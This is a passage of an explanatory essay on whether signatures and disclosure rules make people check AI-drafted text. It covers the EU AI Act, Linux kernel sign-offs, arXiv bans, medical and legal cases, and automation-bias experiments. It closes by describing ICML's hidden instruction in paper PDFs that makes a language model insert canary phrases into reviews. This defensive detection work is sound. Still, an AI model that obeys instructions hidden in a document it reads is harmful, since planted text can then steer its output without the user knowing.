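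Media companies that already follow editorial standards under national and EU media law can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories that want to use the exemption commit to a policy for human review or editorial control before publication, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and outline the measures and staff assigned to reviewing texts before publication. Recording the type of review or what the AI contributed is optional.

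For example, a charity that publishes AI-drafted guides to managing diabetes would, under the code, write down that its head of clinical information is responsible for the guides and that two specialist nurses compare each one with national treatment guidelines. It would also publish a way to contact the responsible person or office. If a guide recommended a dangerous dose, an inspector could see from the policy that the charity employed two nurses, but she might not be able to find out whether either had opened that guide, because the code expressly exempts signatories from documenting individual reviews.

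Sparing them is sensible because a local news site that publishes 40 short items a day would otherwise spend much of its time filling in forms, and editors worry about handing regulators a record of how they decide what to print. The code states that the commitment must not affect media freedom or the protection of sources. But someone who did the work and someone who only wrote a good policy can end up with the same paperwork.

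An organisation that doesn't sign the code can still comply, but it has to show how. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, it may have to compare its own measures with the code's and can expect more requests for information. The code is therefore likely to influence organisations that don't sign it.

### Can a lone author review their own draft?

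Many people who publish AI-assisted text have no editor. Some don't need one to comply with Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, because the law doesn't cover people who use AI in a purely personal capacity. The European Commission's Q&A *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that someone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally. A man who posts AI-drafted thoughts about local politics for his friends and a few strangers doesn't have to follow Article 50(4), but he probably will if he starts charging for a newsletter.

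The newsletter writer then has to label his AI drafts or qualify for the exemption. He can hold editorial responsibility himself, since the guidelines allow an individual to do so. It is less clear whether he can also be the reviewer. The Commission asks for review by "one or more natural persons" with relevant knowledge. One author can satisfy that, and the Commission does not require the reviewer to be somebody else. One of its examples of text that fails the test is an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change. The book fails because no competent person has reviewed it, which suggests that a climate scientist could have published the same book without a label after checking it herself.

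The more natural reading of human review is that a competent author may review their own draft. But the Commission's examples, academic peer review and "professional validation chains", both involve a second person, and a strict regulator could also say that rereading one's own draft is not a deliberate examination. No court has yet had to decide the question.

Even on that reading, the exemption depends on whether the reviewer knows the subject. A pharmacist who writes a newsletter could check an AI draft about flu vaccines and publish it without a label, but she would have to label one about bank regulation unless she knew that field too or found a reviewer who did. Self-review is also weaker than review by someone else. The pharmacist told the chatbot what she wanted to argue, so a fluent version of that argument will seem right to her. A colleague who never saw the instructions is more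 likely to ask where a number came from.

### The mark that review doesn't remove

Article 50(2) separately requires the company that provides the AI system to mark the system's output in a form that software can recognise, which is why Anthropic and other providers have introduced watermarks. If the pharmacist checks every sentence of her article, she can leave off the label, but the watermark stays. A newspaper that runs the article through the provider's detector could then find that AI was involved, even though she had the right to publish it without saying so.

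Providers that already had systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so this situation will become more common.

The exceptions to providers' duty to mark AI output don't match the exemption for publishers. Providers needn't mark output when AI has only corrected grammar or lightly polished the style, and the European Commission puts translation in the same group. But its examples of texts that publishers needn't label include a human-reviewed, AI-supported translation of a human-written article. This seems to imply that publishers would have to label an unreviewed translation of a news article even though the provider needn't mark it. That result is defensible because a mistranslation can mislead readers even when a person wrote the original.

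The duty to mark also doesn't cover source code, including programmers' comments. If a developer uses a model to write a change to the Linux kernel, EU law doesn't require the model's provider to mark it as machine-written, so any such requirement has to come from the kernel's own rules.

### Signing off code

The Linux kernel has had a signature rule since 2004, long before chatbots could write code. After a company claimed to own parts of the kernel, the developers wanted a record of where each contribution came from. They adopted the *Developer Certificate of Origin*, a short statement that contributors accept by adding a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives their name and email address.

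By adding this line, a contributor certifies that at least one of the following is true:

- They created the patch, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- It is based on earlier work whose licence allows them to submit it.
- Someone else who certified the same thing gave it to them, and they haven't changed it.

Contributors who sign the certificate also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution and their sign-off indefinitely. The certificate is a promise about legal rights, not about whether the code works or even whether the signer has read it.

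The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only a person can legally certify the statement it represents. The person who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The sign-off on an AI-assisted patch is therefore now an endorsement as well as a statement about rights.

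The following invented message shows what accompanied such a patch in the summer of 2026:

```
net: stop the card before freeing its buffer

The driver frees the receive buffer while the network card is still running, so a late packet can overwrite memory that another program is using. The driver should stop the card first.

Assisted-by: LLM sparse
Signed-off-by: Maria Lindqvist <maria@example.org>
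```

The opening lines explain the change. In the "Assisted-by" line, the developer discloses help from a large language model (LLM) and an analysis program called sparse. The last line is the signature. Git, the software that stores the kernel's history, keeps the whole message with the code, so a developer who traces a crash to this change in 2036 will know whom to ask.

A patch usually collects more signatures on its way into the kernel, because each maintainer who passes it on adds one. Maintainers are the developers who look after particular parts of the code. For example, the commit (a recorded change) that introduced the AI policy, Levin's *AI Coding Assistants* (2025), carries the sign-off of its writer, Sasha Levin, followed by that of Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation. Newspapers are less precise, since an op-ed's byline names the contributor but not the editor who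 approved it.

The certificate's claim about where code came from is harder to make for AI-generated code. If a model wrote the entire patch, it is debatable whether the person who asked for it created it "in part". She also can't easily tell, even by reading the patch carefully, whether the model reproduced somebody else's code from its training data. By signing, she accepts the risk that the code isn't hers to give, which is useful to the project even though she doesn't know whether it is. She can vouch more reliably for what the code does, because she can run it.

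### Questions after the signature

Unlike most readers of an op-ed, kernel maintainers can question the signer before they rely on what she signed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells contributors to make sure they understand the entire submission and can respond to comments on it. Maintainers send those comments on public mailing lists, so a contributor who agreed with a fluent patch without thinking it through may have to explain why the buffer was safe to free where other developers will see her answer. Kernel maintainers routinely ask the kind of questions that separate Las Vergnas's two researchers.

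The policy also gives instructions to AI tools. An assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, write a fix, test the fix and state what it couldn't test. It must never send anything to the maintainers. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the reason is that maintainers currently waste too much time on unverified reports. These instructions move some of the checking before the human review, so the signer can review test results as well as code. They don't reduce her responsibility if the results are wrong.

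The rules include little about punishment. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) recounts that Levin pushed for an agreed policy at a meeting of maintainers in late 2025 and promised to write it down, without committing to enforce it. In practice, a maintainer who distrusts a patch can decline it and read the same contributor's next patch more sceptically. That hurts a programmer who wants to work on the kernel, but has almost no effect on a stranger who sends one bad patch and disappears.

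### How the kernel lost its disclosure tag

For most of 2026 the Linux kernel project required two attestations, a sign-off and an Assisted-by tag. In October the maintainers decided to drop the tag.

Originally, contributors had to name the tool and the model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening this to "LLM", arguing that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet, who forwarded the proposal, mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags from patches before applying them.

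Another kernel developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to abolish the tag. He argued that not everyone used it, that it advertised AI companies, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, disagreed in a reply quoted in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He didn't care which model a contributor named, but he wanted to know when somebody had used one so that he could review the patch accordingly. If he suspected a contributor had left the tag out, he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them."

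Layton's strongest reply is that an unreliable tag can mislead. If half of the AI-assisted patches carry no tag, a maintainer who is less suspicious of untagged patches is worse off than one who suspects every patch equally.

An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation included the short form, "Assisted-by: LLM". On 15 October, Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported that the tag requirement had been removed, but a day later Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the removal as a proposal. By early November, the kernel's published policy no longer had a section on the tag, but the requirements to review the code and take full responsibility for it were unchanged. Torvalds, who created Linux and still makes the final decisions on it, has called a ban on AI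 "utterly stupid", according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

Slashdot's headline is slightly overstated. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how a patch was created. They agreed only that this information needn't go into the permanent changelog, and suggested that contributors put it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers read the cover letter, but it doesn't normally stay attached to each change in the code's history.

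LPAR fairly objects that when serious defects turn up, nobody will readily be able to tell whether they came from a model. The move preserves what Kroah-Hartman wanted for reviewers, at least from honest contributors, and the sign-off still identifies the person who answers for a defect. But anyone who later wants to measure whether AI-assisted patches cause more crashes will have to search old emails, which makes it harder to judge how well holding that person responsible is working.

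LPAR also argues that the kernel's licence, the GPL, becomes unenforceable if nobody can tell which parts of the code people wrote. The GPL obliges anyone who distributes a modified version to make the source code available, and it depends on copyright. The US Copyright Office doesn't recognise copyright in purely AI-generated material, and wants applicants to identify the parts that people wrote. LPAR's claim looks exaggerated, given that people wrote millions of lines of the kernel before language models existed. But the origin of a text still has legal consequences here that no signature can change, because a person can't acquire copyright in a model's work by promising to answer for it.

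### arXiv's ban for unread papers

arXiv has no formal review by peers to fall back on. Its moderators, most of them volunteers, check whether a paper is a plausible piece of research in the right category, and they don't normally examine its results. Under its code of conduct, each person who signs a paper as an author takes full responsibility for all of its contents, however those contents were generated. Its policy on language tools, which dates from 2023, also wants authors to report significant use of them in line with the customs of their field, and doesn't allow a tool to be an author.

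In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who neglect their responsibility to check what a language model generated, 404 Media reported. It applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check. Dietterich wrote that nobody can trust anything in such a paper. Its authors can't post on arXiv for a year, and after that a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept each of their papers before they can post it.

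Dietterich gave examples of the evidence he had in mind, including a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Others were a chatbot's remark to the user left in the text, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary, and a note that the numbers in a table are only illustrative and the author should replace them with real ones.

arXiv penalizes authors for endorsing a paper they haven't properly checked, not for using AI to draft it, much as Schuklenk recommends for journals. A detector's score of 100 percent therefore wouldn't meet its standard of evidence. A chatbot's note about a table of made-up numbers would, because it shows that nobody read the paper or that whoever did was extremely careless.

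The second part of the penalty, the requirement for prior acceptance, may hurt more than the first. Researchers in fast-moving fields post papers on arXiv to show they had a result first, and a conference can take months to reach a decision. Dietterich's statement gives no end date for the requirement.

The ban may have limited effect because arXiv receives more than 20,000 papers a month, far too many for volunteers to read closely. Software could look up the references automatically, but it may also fail to find a real one that contains a typing error or cites an obscure book. A moderator would have to distinguish these from invented references before anyone is banned for a year.

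A high standard of proof protects the innocent but misses most of the guilty. An author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks the references has removed all the evidence that Dietterich listed, but may still not have understood a mathematical proof in the paper. She could even have a second model check the bibliography and remove stray remarks, and the paper would pass without any person having reviewed it. As models improve, they will invent fewer references, and the absence of bans will be weaker evidence that authors read their papers.

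The rule may also penalise people who did nothing unusual. If every author is fully responsible for the whole paper, a statistician who analysed the data is answerable for references that a colleague added the night before submission. Elish's point about blame falling on people with little control applies here, though less strongly than to the pilots she discusses, because the statistician could have asked to see the final version. The threat of a ban gives the statistician a good reason to ask, but checking the final version will be harder in collaborations with hundreds of authors.

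### Journals and conferences that want both

Medical journals had rules about responsibility for authors well before chatbots. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship:

1. The person made a substantial contribution to the research.
2. They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
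3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, including helping to resolve questions about its accuracy or integrity.

Because the second condition uses the word "or", a researcher who wrote none of the sentences can still be an author if she reviewed them critically. The conditions therefore didn't need to change to accommodate a paper that a model drafted. They still exclude the model as an author because, as the committee stated in 2023, chatbots can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

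The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers on misconduct, reached the same conclusion in the same year and added legal reasons. An AI tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or enter into a copyright agreement. These reasons are more durable than a claim about what chatbots can do, because even a model that never made a mistake still couldn't sign the publisher's contract unless the law changed.

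ICMJE and COPE both ask for disclosure as well as a signature. ICMJE asks authors to disclose AI assistance when they submit a paper and to describe it in the paper. COPE asks them to say which tool they used and how. Other scientists need this information to repeat a study or judge its results, which is a good reason for disclosure that doesn't apply to an op-ed. If a model sorted 3,000 patient records into categories, for example, they need to know which model did it. The reason is weaker if the model only shortened the introduction.

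ICMJE and COPE cannot punish an author directly. That is up to the journal, which can reject, correct or retract a paper and inform the author's university. A retraction stays on a scientist's record permanently, and for most scientists it is a more serious threat than anything a newspaper could do to an outside contributor.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) set two policies on language models for its 2026 conference. Authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of these models, and they were ultimately responsible for what they submitted. Authors had to disclose their use both in the paper and on the submission form. The organisers warned that they could reject a paper without review for breaking either policy, and that reviewers who broke them put their own submissions at risk. This last threat works because many reviewers also submit papers to the conference.

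The two duties are separate, so an author can meet one and break the other. She may describe every use of AI in detail but fail in her responsibility for the contents by leaving in a fake reference that the model generated. She also breaks the rules if she checks every line and produces a sound paper but denies using AI.

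## Do people check what they sign?

Almost every rule that relies on a signature requires the signer to review the text, but hardly anyone sees whether they do. In experiments, people reviewing fluent AI drafts miss many errors, even when they are experts and know a machine wrote the draft. They do better when they already know what the text should contain. Holding them accountable for mistakes also helps in some experiments, though less than a defender of signatures would hope.

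### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Joshua Biro and colleagues published the closest experiment in the journal npj Digital Medicine in 2025. Many American patients message their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems now use AI to draft replies, which doctors edit and send under their own names. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises the design. Biro's team recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them, but the replies did not go to real patients.

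Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and on average they missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error.

The errors differed a good deal in how much harm they could do:

- One draft misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
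- One answered a message about a child who showed textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment, with general remarks about stomach viruses.

Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the reply about the child, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A doctor might let a typo pass because the patient will still understand the message, but this error was serious, and evidently that didn't make it stand out.

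Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without editing them. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited a given draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as proof of review would have passed those replies.

In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations. People monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable, and 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. A doctor who already thinks a patient has a stomach bug will also be less critical of a draft that gives the same diagnosis. Afterwards, 90 percent of the participants said they trusted the drafts and 75 percent thought they were safe to use.

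The study is small, so if 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 85 percent. Four errors are too few to show which kinds are hardest to catch. No comparison group wrote replies from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether patients would have received better advice without the AI. A bad reply also couldn't harm anyone or lead to a lawsuit, which may have made the participants less careful than they are at work.

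Doctors do seem choosier in real clinics. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4 percent of the AI drafts prepared for them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly every draft. But a doctor may discard a draft because it is long-winded, and neither finding shows how many errors reached patients.

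Editing the drafts also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a patient portal in which errors and unnecessary detail in the drafts added to physicians' work. If a hospital buys such a tool to save time, doctors therefore save more of it by checking the drafts less carefully.

### Notes that doctors dictated

O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in medicine and dentistry. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Most of that improvement happened before anyone signed, so the figures support signatures less than they seem to. They are also older than the review's date suggests.

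The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that American doctors dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how somebody read the note and so affect the patient's care.

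| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 138 of 217 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 32 of 217 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 17 of 217 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists, who signed nothing, removed most of the errors. The doctors then removed 133 of the 461 that remained (29 percent), including 20 of the 41 clinically significant ones (49 percent). They caught clinically significant errors more often than trivial ones, and at a higher rate than the physicians in Biro's experiment, who caught about a third of errors.

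There is good reason to expect that. The doctors who dictated the 2016 notes had examined the patient themselves, so they could compare each note with what they remembered saying. Speech recognition also makes some obvious mistakes, such as "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry in a note about a patient who hit another car. The reply about stomach viruses contained no obvious mistakes, and the physicians who read it had never met the child.

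Even so, some errors remained in the signed notes. One doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours *as needed*. The software dropped "as needed", neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back, and the signed note had the patient taking the drug every four hours regardless. Missing words made up 35 percent of the errors in the raw transcripts and 41 percent of those in the signed notes, which suggests that reviewers are worse at noticing missing words than other errors.

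This is worrying for newer tools, which listen to a whole consultation and write a summary. O'Kane and colleagues cite earlier work in which invented content appeared in 1.47 percent of the notes' sentences and omissions affected 3.45 percent of the transcripts' sentences. To spot an omission, a reader has to remember what the note should have included. Biro and Ratwani tested two such tools in a simulation with 11 scripted consultations and found 127 errors in 44 draft notes, most often omissions. Physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend about an hour and a half correcting notes.

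### What a lawyer's signature certifies

American federal courts attach a precise meaning to a lawyer's signature. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion in a civil case. A person without a lawyer signs for herself. Whoever presents the paper to the court certifies four things, to the best of her knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

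- She isn't filing it for an improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
- Its denials of the other side's facts are justified by the evidence, or reasonably based on a lack of information.

A judge may punish someone who breaches the rule, but only as much as needed to deter her and others from similar breaches.

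The signer must make a reasonable inquiry but doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct. A lawyer who reads the relevant cases and misunderstands one may well have complied. If she cites a case that doesn't exist, she almost certainly hasn't, because looking it up would have exposed the problem at once. arXiv treats invented references as evidence against authors for the same reason.

Courts keep finding invented cases in signed filings, so a signature isn't enough to make people check. A signature on a court filing should be among the most effective, because the signer is usually a trained professional who could lose her licence, the other side has every incentive to find her mistakes, and a judge will read the result.

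### Two thousand cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of these cases. It held 129 cases from 12 countries in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content in at least 129 documented court cases*. By late April 2026 it held 1,352. On 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. Charlotin had been adding about five cases a day since April.

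Many of the people in the database had no lawyer. Of 50 decisions that Charlotin lists from 4 to 17 November 2025, 29 concern people who represented themselves and 19 concern lawyers. The other two concern an expert witness, who lost his entire fee, and a judge in Colombia, whose order a higher court quashed. The Decoder's headline, which attributes the fake material to lawyers, therefore probably overstates their share of it.

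Charlotin lists no sanction for 21 of those 50 decisions, and in 13 the court only warned or admonished the person responsible. Four brought a financial penalty, from $1 to $28,000. The largest, against a lawyer in Colorado, was a $3,000 fine plus $25,000 in costs. A judge in Vermont ordered a lawyer to file the court's decision in every other case he was handling in the state's superior court. In Minnesota, a man without a lawyer admitted that he had relied on a drafting tool and apologised. The court dismissed his complaint but declined to pursue sanctions under Rule 11.

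A fake citation doesn't necessarily lose the case, either. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI, and still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that such a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters", but that some win because they were right on the merits.

The most obvious reason the count keeps rising is that more people use chatbots to prepare court papers, which would produce more invented citations even if everyone checked as carefully as before. Specialist legal tools also make things up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in leading legal research products. A lawyer who pays for such a product may reasonably feel safer with it than with a free chatbot,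 and so check less.

Signing may also prompt less thought when people do it often. Fuller thought that a wax seal made people pause, but a litigator who signs several filings a week probably doesn't pause over each one. Rule 11 penalties come only after somebody has noticed the problem, and a lawyer with a filing due at midnight can easily ignore a possible reprimand in three months.

Some courts have responded with more specific requirements. UNC Law Library mentions a change to court rules requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". This adds little to what a reasonable inquiry already involves, but it tells people exactly what to look up. It won't stop someone who delegates the verification too. In one of Charlotin's cases, a man suing in Indiana without a lawyer got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further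 hallucinations.

### Why the count is not a failure rate

The database can't measure how often signers fail to check, mainly because nobody knows how many court papers AI has helped to write. The 2,184 cases would be a failure rate of about 2 percent if there were 100,000 such papers, but about 0.02 percent if there were 10 million. The growth in the count is just as ambiguous. It rose about 17-fold between the spring of 2025 and October 2026, but if the number of AI-assisted filings rose 30-fold, people became more careful.

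The number of cases is also uncertain. Charlotin includes a case only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and usually only if it found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody looked up and those that the other side spotted but the judge ignored. Detection has probably improved, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and Charlotin has built software that checks references. Some of the increase may therefore come from better detection of an existing problem.

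Most entries also concern fake citations, which are the easiest errors to prove. A lawyer who checks that all her cases exist, but not that they support her argument, is much less likely to appear in the database. The database does show that lawyers have signed a large number of filings without doing even a simple check, despite the risk of professional penalties. The share of all signed, AI-assisted filings that these represent is unknown.

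### Automation bias

Carelessness explains some of these failures, but Biro's physicians missed errors in drafts they had read. Psychologists call one cause *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions and to discount evidence against them. It can lead to an *omission error*, in which someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't point it out, like the doctors who sent the reply about stomach viruses. It can also lead to a *commission error*, in which someone follows the system's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

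In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes measuring both kinds with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. The students had to respond whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events. Skitka told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

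The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students who never had an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six directions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its directions were correct about 82 percent of the time when the actual figure was 94 percent.

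The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others. AI drafting could likewise make a hospital's letters better on average while making the people who sign them worse at catching the remaining errors.

Experience protects people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. This gives some support for requiring a competent signer, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

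Some evidence also suggests that experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies of automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. When experts did tasks that resembled their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. It suggests that lack of incentive explains much of the effect. Biro's physicians are an exception, because answering patients is their real job. Still, if lack of incentive is the main cause, a signature might help.

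### Does having to answer for errors help?

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, published in 2000. Participants who were told they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. This is the most encouraging result for supporters of signatures, though the participants were not professionals.

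Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference to their performance. But those who said they felt accountable, both for their performance and for how they worked with the automation, double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

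One possible explanation for the contrast is that pilots already answer for what they do, so an experimenter's reminder added little. If so, a new attestation should have the most effect on people who have never had to answer for a text, such as an employee who forwards AI summaries to colleagues, and the least on lawyers, who have signed court filings under Rule 11 for decades.

Experiments with chatbots have mostly used money in place of accountability. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, researchers at the Wharton business school gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant they had secretly set to be right or wrong. Compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who used the assistant also became more confident,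 even after errors.

In the third of these experiments, half of the 450 participants got a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent for the others. That is a large improvement, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Because they got both the bonus and the feedback, the comparison doesn't show how much each one helped. People who sign a letter or an op-ed rarely learn of a mistake right away, if they ever do, so signing probably gives them only an incentive to be accurate, which is probably weaker than feedback.

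Another experiment used a chatbot that was usually wrong, so that trusting it would be unreasonable. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that paying people for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9 to 16 percent among those with the chatbot. People without it got 27 percent right. A better model would do less damage, but the result shows that people with a reason to be accurate can still do worse than if they had never seen the AI's answer.

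The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Most approval screens have this flaw, because a reviewer can approve a draft with one click but has to write the letter themselves if they reject it.

People also check less when they think of the AI as a colleague who can share the blame. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment in which about 1,200 managers had 20 minutes to review the same five documents containing planted errors. Some were told that an AI tool had produced the documents, and others that the work came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them. According to BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), the managers who reviewed the AI employee's work found 18 percent fewer errors. They also assigned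 9 percentage points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

*Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports a narrower result, a 16 percent drop in checking among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Those managers also relied more on further reviews by other people. SUCCESS reports that 98 percent of managers in the control group asked for another review when it was free, and 45 percent when it had a price. A document can therefore be signed by several people who each expected someone else to read it properly.

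### Answering for the result or for the check

Most of these experiments rewarded people for getting the right result. An organisation could instead hold a signer accountable for the procedure, by having her explain what she checked and how, whether or not the text contained a mistake. The pilots who checked more felt accountable both for how they worked with the automation and for their performance, so we can't tell which of the two led them to check more.

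Holding signers accountable for the outcome is simple to understand and leaves them free to check in whatever way works best, but it depends heavily on luck. Suppose one AI-drafted reply in 50 contains a serious error, and one such error in ten comes to light. A doctor who sends every draft unread will face about one complaint per 500 replies. A careful colleague who misses one error may face the same complaint. If the clinic instead picks one reply in 50 at random and asks the doctor how she checked it, she has to explain herself ten times as often, and her answer will differ from her colleague's.

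Rule 11 sets a standard for procedure, requiring lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, but judges hardly ever examine that inquiry until a bad outcome, such as a fake case, has turned up. A lawyer who checks nothing never has to describe her inquiry if the cases she cites happen to be real. The kernel's maintainers come closer to holding people accountable for procedure, since they can question a contributor about a patch even when it works.

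iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* passes on advice from two researchers, Le and Kunz, to use both. Employees should know that somebody will ask them what they reviewed and why they approved it, and also that they will answer for the outcome. This is sensible, because accountability for procedure alone invites people to do whatever the auditor looks for and nothing else. A doctor who expects questions about drug names will check the drug names, and could still tell the parents of a child with ketoacidosis about stomach viruses.

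## Do people tell the truth about how a text was made?

A process declaration requires less of a signer than an endorsement, because she only has to report what she did, but people often report it wrongly or not at all. In an anonymous survey at one large conference in 2026, more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers under a no-AI rule admitted using AI, and the organisers had caught none of them. Most researchers don't say in their papers whether they used AI, although far more disclose it when a conference or publisher asks directly.

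### Hidden phrases at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers for its 2026 meeting, and nearly 18,000 reviewers judged them. Researchers disagree about whether reviewers should use AI, so the organisers adopted two policies. The no-AI policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. The limited-use policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own prose, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Under both policies, ICML held reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews.

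Authors could insist on the no-AI policy for their papers, and reviewers said which policy they preferred. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that no reviewer who strongly preferred limited AI use was placed under the no-AI policy. The reviewers they later penalised had either asked for that policy or said they could accept it.

To catch machine-written reviews, the organisers also added an instruction to each paper's PDF that a language model would read but a person wouldn't see. The instruction was to include two phrases, picked at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, in any review the model wrote. If a reviewer uploaded the paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent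 of the time.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* to protect people who happen to write like a chatbot. It relies on randomly chosen phrases, which don't depend on anyone's style. The ICML organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the no-AI policy. A person also read every flagged review to check whether the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only commenting on it.

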